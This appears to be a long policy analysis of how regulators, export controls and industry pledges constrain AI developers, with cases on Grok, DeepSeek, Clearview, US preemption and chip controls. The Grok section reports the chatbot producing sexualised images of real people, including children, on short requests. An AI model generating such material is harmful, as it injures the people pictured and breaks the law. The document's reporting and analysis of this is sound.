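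A company that can easily tell where its visitors are can limit a law's protections mostly to the people it covers. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared 525 popular websites from several countries. Visitors in Germany and Spain had about half as many connections to tracking companies as visitors outside the EU. About 28% of the sites showed a cookie consent banner in every country, while many others showed one mainly in the EU. The study calls the second pattern a "Brussels shield", because the law protects Europeans without doing much for anyone else.

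The EU AI Act has had a modest effect on other countries' laws. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* predicted this, and *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that the act's complexity and upfront costs deter other governments. However, California postponed its law on labelling AI-generated content until 2 August 2026, the date of the matching EU rule, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*. For frontier models, CSIS found that the EU code and the American state bills all require developers to adopt and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks.

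The companies may have done more than Brussels to produce that agreement. CSIS also found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while the strictest bills failed. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes an alternative theory in which the EU's act is one approach among several and governments learn from one another. On present evidence, this theory fits frontier rules better than the idea that Brussels sets them for everyone.

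### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would undress people in photographs on request, including children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. That number, though alarming even as a rough figure, is probably an estimate rather than a minimum, because it matches one that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, projected from a sample of 20,000 images.

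Authorities in many countries responded, with very different powers. The last two rows come from The Brussels Times (2026) and Vergnolle.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | India's technology ministry | Gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful material and report back |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year |
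| 9 January | X | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Opened an investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI, followed two days later by a demand to stop |
| 14 January | X | Said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users |
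| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors; UK data protection regulator | Searched X's Paris office; opened investigations of X and xAI |
| 17 February | Ireland's data protection regulator | Opened an inquiry into X |
| 2 December | EU | A ban on AI systems that make such images began to apply (The Brussels Times) |
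| 3 December | European Commission | Its case from January was still open (Vergnolle) |

X made its first change seven days after the Indian order and a broader one after twelve days, before any authority had fined it over the images. The overlap seems to have helped because officials with different laws could act without first agreeing on a common position. Indonesia could block access in a day while the Commission was still collecting documents. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had promised further safeguards. It is impossible to say which authority mattered most, because so many acted within the same fortnight and X was also facing a public outcry.

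The changes were incomplete. The January restriction covered Grok's account on X, and Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised pictures from Grok in later tests. X also said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where that was illegal. This is the cheap location filter from the earlier example, and whether it protected the person pictured depended on where the user was.

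By December the Commission still hadn't decided whether X had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to Vergnolle, X had filed three yearly risk reports without mentioning Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, so X should have covered it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid scrutiny of a dangerous feature by treating it as a separate service.

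Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules when it hasn't enforced the ones it has, and her impatience is understandable after eleven months. But the new ban avoids the problem she identifies, because it applies to an AI system whether or not the system belongs to a platform. The law firm William Fry's guide, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), explains that a provider may not offer a system in the EU if its purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child abuse material. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without significant technical modification, if its provider hasn't installed adequate safeguards, and a line in the terms of use is unlikely to be enough.

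Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed this test, since a user needed only a short request and a photograph. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban came too late for those images, and the Commission is still consulting, until 8 January 2027, on guidelines for applying it.

Even this single European rule has many enforcers. National authorities will handle most cases, while the Commission's AI Office alone oversees certain systems, including those built into very large platforms. Ireland alone has named 15 authorities to supervise the AI Act. With responsibility this divided, a small "nudification" app could escape every authority's attention, although victims can also go directly to court. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their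 services. Losing access to an app store would be harder for an obscure developer to ignore than a letter from the Commission.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what personal data it collected and where the data went. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from the Italian app stores. The authority had made DeepSeek harder to get, but it hadn't obtained satisfactory answers or better protection for people who used it anyway, and anyone in Italy could still download the open-weight models.

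South Korea got further with DeepSeek. The company appointed a local representative, admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean privacy law, and on 15 February suspended new downloads of its app on the regulator's recommendation. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text they had typed, to firms in China and the United States without consent. By then DeepSeek had stopped sending that text to a company linked to ByteDance. It also published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of having their text used for training. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

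The Italian and South Korean regulators had similar complaints, and both had some control over distribution through app stores. The main difference was that DeepSeek accepted the South Korean regulator's authority and could see a way back into that market. It is unclear why it did so in South Korea and not in Italy. It may have cared more about Korean users, or it may have learned from the Italian order two weeks earlier. If it learned from that order, Italy's apparent failure helped South Korea succeed, as defenders of overlapping regulation would expect.

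Another Italian authority, the competition regulator, later had more success. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek wasn't warning users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and closed it around the turn of the year after the company made binding commitments to improve the warnings. But improving a warning takes little effort. None of these authorities asked DeepSeek to publish a safety framework or test whether its models could help someone build a weapon, and a data protection authority would have had little power to require either.

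### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collected billions of photographs from the internet and built a tool that lets police search for a person by face. European authorities found that this broke data protection law, and several fined the company.

| Authority | Penalties | Known to have been paid |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
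| France, 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | Nothing |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Nothing |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million | Nothing; the company challenged the fine in the courts |

The four EU countries fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, saying that Clearview had ignored the EU authorities' decisions. Clearview had no office in the EU and said it had no customers there. The authorities therefore had nothing to seize and no service to block, and a fifth fine of €20 million would probably have made no difference.

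Regulators and plaintiffs with power over Clearview's customers or assets did better. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for unlawfully using the tool. The police, unlike Clearview, couldn't avoid the regulator by leaving Sweden. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in Illinois under a state law on biometric data. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed to stop selling its database of faces to most private companies throughout the United States, not just in Illinois. In a separate class action, a federal court in 2025 approved a settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million. They may wait a long time for the money, but their claim is on an asset that an American court can reach.

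### What made the difference

The number of authorities alone explains little about whether a developer complies. Five authorities fined Clearview without collecting anything, while one regulator in Seoul got DeepSeek to change how it handled data. That regulator had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to keep its South Korean users. Grok's owner had even more that regulators could reach, including European offices, advertisers and subscribers.

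Control of distribution is more limited. It let Indonesia and Malaysia act before anyone had finished an investigation, and the app stores could give Italy and South Korea similar leverage. But governments can use it only to remove a product or threaten to. Any improvement depends on the developer wanting to return to the market, and with open-weight models there may be nothing to remove.

Officials could act quickly on Grok partly because some of the images were plainly illegal. Sexual images of children are a crime almost everywhere, so officials from Delhi to Sacramento did not first have to settle what the law meant, and xAI had no large market where it could defend the worst images as lawful. European authorities were also confident that Clearview had broken the law, but Clearview could carry on in much of the United States, where its business was legal.

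These three cases are well known, and regulators may have quietly given up on many others. They also involved conduct that the public could see. Anyone could post a picture that Grok had made, but the public has no way to notice when a developer skips testing whether its model can help someone make biological weapons. For hidden conduct like this, ten authorities are not much better than one unless at least one can demand the company's records and share what it finds.

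### One rulebook for the United States

In the United States, this dispute is about federal preemption of state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to get much of the same result without Congress through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

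In 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's politicians had already postponed the old law in 2025, before the executive order. Because the state acted before a ruling, the lawsuits did not settle whether the order's legal theory was sound.

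A White House letter apparently stopped an AI bill in Utah. HB 286, sponsored by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

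This kind of pressure doesn't always work. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. But the Colorado and Utah cases show that the federal government can weaken the patchwork without legally overriding any of it.

#### What the industry and the states say

CCIA wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate where CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made the case for it. He said some laws require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. States may also define AI products differently, and the cost of keeping up falls hardest on small businesses, which may withdraw from states with difficult rules.

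Contradictory rules are the strongest part of this case, because a company can't obey both, however much it spends. Duplicate rules are a smaller problem. If 50 states each required a safety framework with the same contents, a developer could write one and send each state a copy.

The industry's best-known estimate is much weaker evidence. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, so it is of little use for measuring what the laws cost companies in compliance.

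Counts of state bills can also overstate how many conflicting rules a frontier developer faces. States have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Most of these have nothing to do with the safety of frontier models. The three laws that do apply to frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois, are fairly similar, and the centre describes them as apparently an intentionally coordinated set.

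The states reply that they are testing ideas while Congress does nothing. At the same debate, Fiefia called them "laboratories of democracy", a description that has some merit. According to CSIS, an early California bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it, and none of the later state bills includes the requirement. Lawmakers in California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluation but dropped it, while Illinois kept a version of it.

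However, a developer uses largely the same models and staff to serve every state, so if Illinois's audits make it more careful, Californians benefit too. Comparing the two states would then show no difference even if the audits worked very well. It would be better to compare companies before and after the audits begin, or to compare companies large enough to need an audit with those just below the threshold.

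#### The FRONTIER Act

The leading attempt at a federal law began in June 2026 as a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would have written the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A daily penalty would at least have settled how to count a violation that lasts for weeks, which remains unclear in California.

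Most of the objections were to the freeze. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to challenge other state measures. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that three years is a very long time in AI.

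When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, it covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These three areas are the core of the existing frontier laws and of Utah's failed bill. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the ban to floor preemption, which leaves more protective state laws in force. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

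A federal floor would close gaps in states that have no frontier law and leave the strictest states free to go further. It would also create disputes about which laws are "more protective". Suppose the federal law required a yearly audit and incident reports within 15 days, and a state required reports within 72 hours but no audit. A court that compared the laws as a whole might strike down the state's, while one that compared them clause by clause would keep the 72-hour deadline. The second approach would preserve more safety rules, but also more of the differences between states that companies complain about. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying which comparison courts should use.

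The elections of November 2026 made a federal floor more likely to pass the House. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats there and 56 in the Senate. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Until one passes, a developer that dislikes a state law can still hope that the federal government will sue the state, withhold money from it or write a letter opposing the law.

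### Evidence that would favour either reading

The quickest test would be to send Grok the same requests from Dublin, Dallas and Jakarta, now that the EU ban applies, and compare how often it refuses. Researchers could use photographs of themselves, with written consent. Equal refusal rates would suggest that strict markets are protecting everyone, while a high rate only in Dublin would mean that the ban protects only Europeans. The researchers would need to repeat the test after a few months, because a company can tighten its filters everywhere during a scandal and relax them once attention fades.

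For frontier models, the Illinois audits will be more informative. If developers have every model they train audited and fix the problems found before releasing the model anywhere, one medium-sized state will have changed practice worldwide. If they instead have a subsidiary outside the law's reach train or sell their riskiest models, that would be the regulatory arbitrage that critics predict. A developer's complete withdrawal from Illinois would be harder to interpret, because other states might adopt the audits or be deterred from doing so.

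Cihon and colleagues suggested tracking whether institutions contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. After the next serious incident, investigators could find out when each authority learned of the danger, whom it told, and why it did or didn't act. If several had known part of the story and each had assumed that another was dealing with it, the case for a single body would be much stronger. It would be weaker if a regulator in one country had obtained a developer's test records and another had used them to stop a dangerous release.

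## Whether control of chips, cloud services and markets reaches developers outside every agreement

A developer that has signed no code of practice still needs advanced chips, data centres to run them in, a way to distribute its models, and users. It gets most of these from other companies. A government with no power over the developer may still be able to restrict it without its consent by forbidding those companies to supply it.

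A recent example is Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, which had signed a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia's B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre. The United States bars the sale of these chips to China. Moonshot withdrew in November 2026, within days of a new American rule on such rentals, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), which cites The Information. It had reportedly agreed to pay about half the price in advance, when 15% is typical, so it probably wanted the chips badly. The rule changed Moonshot's plans but did not require it to test a model or publish a safety framework.

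### Who can refuse service, and under what law

| Step | Who can refuse | Law or power behind the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips | Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung | US export rules on advanced chips |
| Selling chips | Nvidia, AMD and their resellers | US export licences, and the Entity List, a trade blacklist of named companies |
| Renting out computing power | Data centres and cloud providers | The US rule of November 2026; contracts with chip suppliers |
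| Supplying a model to users | The developer, an app store or a site that hosts models | Terms of service; orders under the EU AI Act or national law |
| Using a model | Businesses and public bodies | Purchasing rules, such as Australia's 2025 ban on DeepSeek on government devices |

American law reaches foundries in Taiwan and South Korea because the United States claims control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Since November, foundries have generally needed a licence to supply such chips to Chinese designers that the US government hasn't approved. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

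The law on renting out computing power is less settled. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, used to advise that such rentals fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed that bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it hasn't become law. A data centre operator could therefore argue in court that BIS has claimed a power Congress never gave it.

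A supplier can impose limits by contract without such authority. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

The last two steps affect a developer's sales more than its research. App stores and national blocks put pressure on Grok's owner, but a developer with enough chips can keep training models even if nobody abroad is allowed to buy them.

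### Licences for Chinese buyers

The United States loosened its policy on chip sales to China before tightening it. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would consider applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

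Between December and May, companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%, according to congressional records (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD (The Straits Times, 2026, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). The Pentagon lists all four as companies backed by the Chinese military.

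Very few of these chips seem to have arrived. None had shipped by May, according to Lau and colleagues. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. American controls explain little of this shortfall, since Washington had granted the licences. Beijing blocked H200 imports at the border to protect its own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

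Under the licence terms in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory must test the chips in every shipment. These terms cover supply and security, but they don't require anyone to test the models that the buyer trains on the chips. Alibaba, whose cloud business never signed the Seoul commitments, could therefore get its licences without publishing a safety framework.

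### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to press reports summarised in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting restricted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors haven't charged it.

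The American investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's sales stopped and following a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that BIS also listed six other companies in Southeast Asia, including a unit of Alibaba, which denies having diverted chips.

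Nvidia, Megaspeed's main supplier, stopped supplying it long before the government required it to. But Nvidia acted only after officials had asked for its records, and it may have expected a ban, so the case doesn't show that suppliers will police their customers unprompted.

An Entity List designation makes it hard for a company to buy more chips, but doesn't take away the ones it has. Malaysia could close part of that gap. It plans to tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies, according to NextShark, which cites The Star.

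A blacklist also restrains only the companies a government chooses to list. DeepSeek is one of the best-known developers outside the Seoul commitments. The United States has so far held off listing it, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

### The November rule on renting chips abroad

BIS's interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers chips that never enter China. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A subsidiary with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. The rule treats companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes the same way.

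The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. That is very low for frontier training. At a realistic rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 760 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the point at which California's SB 53 starts to apply.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If a data centre won't give enough information about its customers, exporters can't claim ignorance and ship anyway. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the supplier reports the sale.

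ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent abroad about a fifth of their total computing power, and about a third of the computing power they could use to train the most advanced models. It thinks the rule could add six months to the American lead if the Commerce Department enforces it. These figures are rough. In April, before it changed its model, ChinaTalk put the rented share of the total at more than a third.

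Developers who lose access to foreign chips can replace some of them with domestic ones. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. But Tom's Hardware puts China's supply of domestic AI chips this year at up to 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million, so most Chinese developers probably can't do without foreign chips yet.

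Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that its leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or a similar safeguard. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, including those from Dutch and Japanese companies.

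### Controls that depend on nationality

These measures serve national security, and whether they restrict a developer depends mainly on where it or its parent company is based. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The requirement gives developers no reason to become more careful, because a Chinese developer that invited outside auditors in would still need a licence, while a careless developer in Texas would not.

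The controls may still reduce risk, because a developer with fewer chips takes longer to build a dangerous model. But safety tests also use computing power, and a developer that is short of it may cut the tests before it cuts training.

The November rule exempts one type of customer use, computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS evidently thinks it can tell some uses of a data centre from others. It could try something similar for safety, for instance by making licences easier to get for data centres whose customers submit to independent testing.

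### Reporting duties for cloud providers

Cloud providers already know who pays them and how many chips each customer uses. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that the US government require providers to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks must verify theirs (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). In later work, Heim and others suggested that providers could also keep records, check what customers report and help enforce the rules.

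In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without completing the rule.

A cloud provider can report how much computing power a customer rents without reading the customer's data. Suppose it rents 10,000 H100s to one developer for 90 days. At the rate used above, the developer can perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk but is below California's threshold. A regulator could add up the reports from every provider the developer uses and ask the developer for its safety framework. If the developer refused, the regulator could order the providers to stop serving it.

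Control of cloud services would reach a developer that had signed no agreement, and it would address the developer's conduct. But the cloud provider's records would show only how much computing the developer used, so someone else would have to judge whether its safety tests were adequate.

The amount of computing used to train a model is also becoming a worse guide to what the model can do. Ansari explains that a model trained with 10^24 operations may match one trained with 10^26 if it does much more computing each time someone uses it. He rates twenty ways to oversee models in use and finds none adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. The ratings are mostly his own judgement, since a second person checked only seven of the twenty.

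The closest American precedent for conditional access is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It was meant to open access to chips and advanced models for those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. For example, a company could get a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries if it reported to BIS and kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The conditions mostly concerned guarding chips and model weights. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

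### Trading only with countries that enforce minimum standards

Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed a broader scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which they call jurisdictional certification. It would work roughly like this:

1. An international body sets minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. The body checks whether each country has put the standards into law and enforces them. It certifies countries, and leaves individual developers to national regulators.
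3. Certified countries refuse to import goods that uncertified countries produced with the help of AI.
4. Certified countries can also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified ones.

A whole country could then lose access to chips and foreign customers because one developer ignored best practice. That would be unfair to careful companies there, but it would give them a reason to press their government to act.

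Whether a government gives in depends on how many others have joined. Suppose a country earns $2 billion a year by hosting developers that want lax rules, and makes $10 billion in profit from exports that the scheme would cover. It does better to join only if certified countries buy more than 20% of those exports, because staying out would then lose it more than $2 billion. The scheme therefore needs some large economies early on. It would be in trouble if the United States or China refused to take part, because cutting off trade with either would hurt the members so much that the threat might not be credible.

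### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol shows that a threat of this kind can coexist with nearly universal membership. Starting in 1990, its members banned imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, and in 1993 they also banned exports to them. Later bans covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt a country that hadn't joined if it showed that it met the same limits. By 2009, every United Nations member state had joined the treaty.

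It is hard to say how much the bans contributed. In 1990 the members also agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and China and India joined over the next two years. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell. Since most countries joined, members rarely had to impose the bans.

Trade bans would be harder to apply to AI. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but can't tell from a chair whether its maker designed it with an uncertified model. The protocol's members faced the same difficulty when they considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, and in 1993 they decided that such a ban wasn't feasible. Trager's import ban would depend on checking how goods were made. His restriction on chip exports looks more practical, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones.

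### Models that anyone can download

Control of inputs is strongest before a developer trains a model, and mostly disappears once the developer publishes the weights. A model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of one) needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Training it with 10^26 operations therefore takes nearly 400 billion times as much computation as producing a 1,000-word answer, which is about 1,300 tokens and takes 2.6 × 10^14 operations. The user still needs enough memory to hold the model, but one server is often enough, and nobody has to approve the download.

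Ansari cites work arguing that capable open-weight models have made control of computing power partly obsolete. "Partly" seems right, because the next, more capable model will still need a large cluster.

How long a restraint can last therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this also roughly estimates the gap between open and closed models. In October 2025 Epoch had compared open and closed models directly and estimated an average gap of only about three months.

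Suppose a closed developer releases a model in January 2027 with safeguards that stop users from getting help with cyberattacks. If open models trail by three months, anyone can download a similarly capable model in April, and if they trail by seven, in August. The closed developer's restraint would therefore delay access to that help by only three to seven months. If chip controls added ChinaTalk's estimate of six months to the seven-month gap, the date would move from August 2027 to February 2028.

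These figures all describe general capability, and a particular dangerous skill could spread sooner or later than the average. An open-weight developer could also leave that skill out of its model or delay its release, but current chip controls give it no reason to do so.

### What would show a change in safety practice

The data centre licences due by 17 February 2027 could be used to test whether input controls can make developers more careful. According to ChinaTalk, BIS will decide them case by case and hasn't said what factors it will consider. BIS could make one licence conditional on the Chinese customer letting an outside evaluator test its next model. If the evaluator found a serious fault and the customer delayed the model to fix it, while similar developers without such a condition tested no more than before, that would be good evidence that control of chips can change how developers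 behave.

Without such a condition, researchers could still compare what Moonshot published about its safety tests before and after it lost the Indonesian contract. Slower releases with the same amount of testing would suggest that the rule had only delayed the company, while fewer tests would suggest that the chip shortage was making its models less safe.

DeepSeek's V5 model will help show how long the United States can use chips to bargain. If DeepSeek trains it mainly on Huawei's chips and it performs as well as American models released around the same time, an offer of Nvidia chips in return for safety testing will be worth much less to Chinese developers. If V5 performs much worse, they will have more reason to accept the offer.

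## Whether weak measures lead to stronger ones or take their place

A pledge that changes little by itself could still help if it leads to a law, or do harm if it prevents one. Defenders of imperfect measures expect pledges to lead to laws. Legislators can copy a pledge's text, and a developer that already follows the pledge has less reason to fight a law that requires the same things. Critics expect pledges to reduce the demand for laws. Once companies announce that they are dealing with a problem, voters and officials may turn to other issues, and the companies can tell legislators who are still interested that a law is unnecessary.

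Even when a law follows a pledge, a stricter law might have passed without the pledge. Suppose that without a pledge there is a 30% chance that Congress passes a strict law, which removes half of the risk, and that otherwise nothing happens. On average, this removes 15% of the risk. With a pledge, the chance of the strict law falls to 10%, but there is a 60% chance of a modest law that removes 15% of the risk. In the remaining 30% of cases, no law passes and the pledge alone removes 5%. The average is then 15.5%, barely higher than without the pledge, even though the chance that some law passes has risen from 30% to 70%.

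Nobody knows the real numbers for AI. Other industries have a longer record, and researchers have measured parts of it.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but each could decide by how much. They graded their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

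In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the mandatory reports of toxic chemical releases from 3,606 American chemical factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so one pound of the worst counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each factory by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

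The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others making similar products. Many of the worst polluters joined, whereas critics of AI codes often worry that the least careful developers will stay out. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a smoke screen by making careful and careless companies look alike. xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments and later got an F for safety, may be a similar case.

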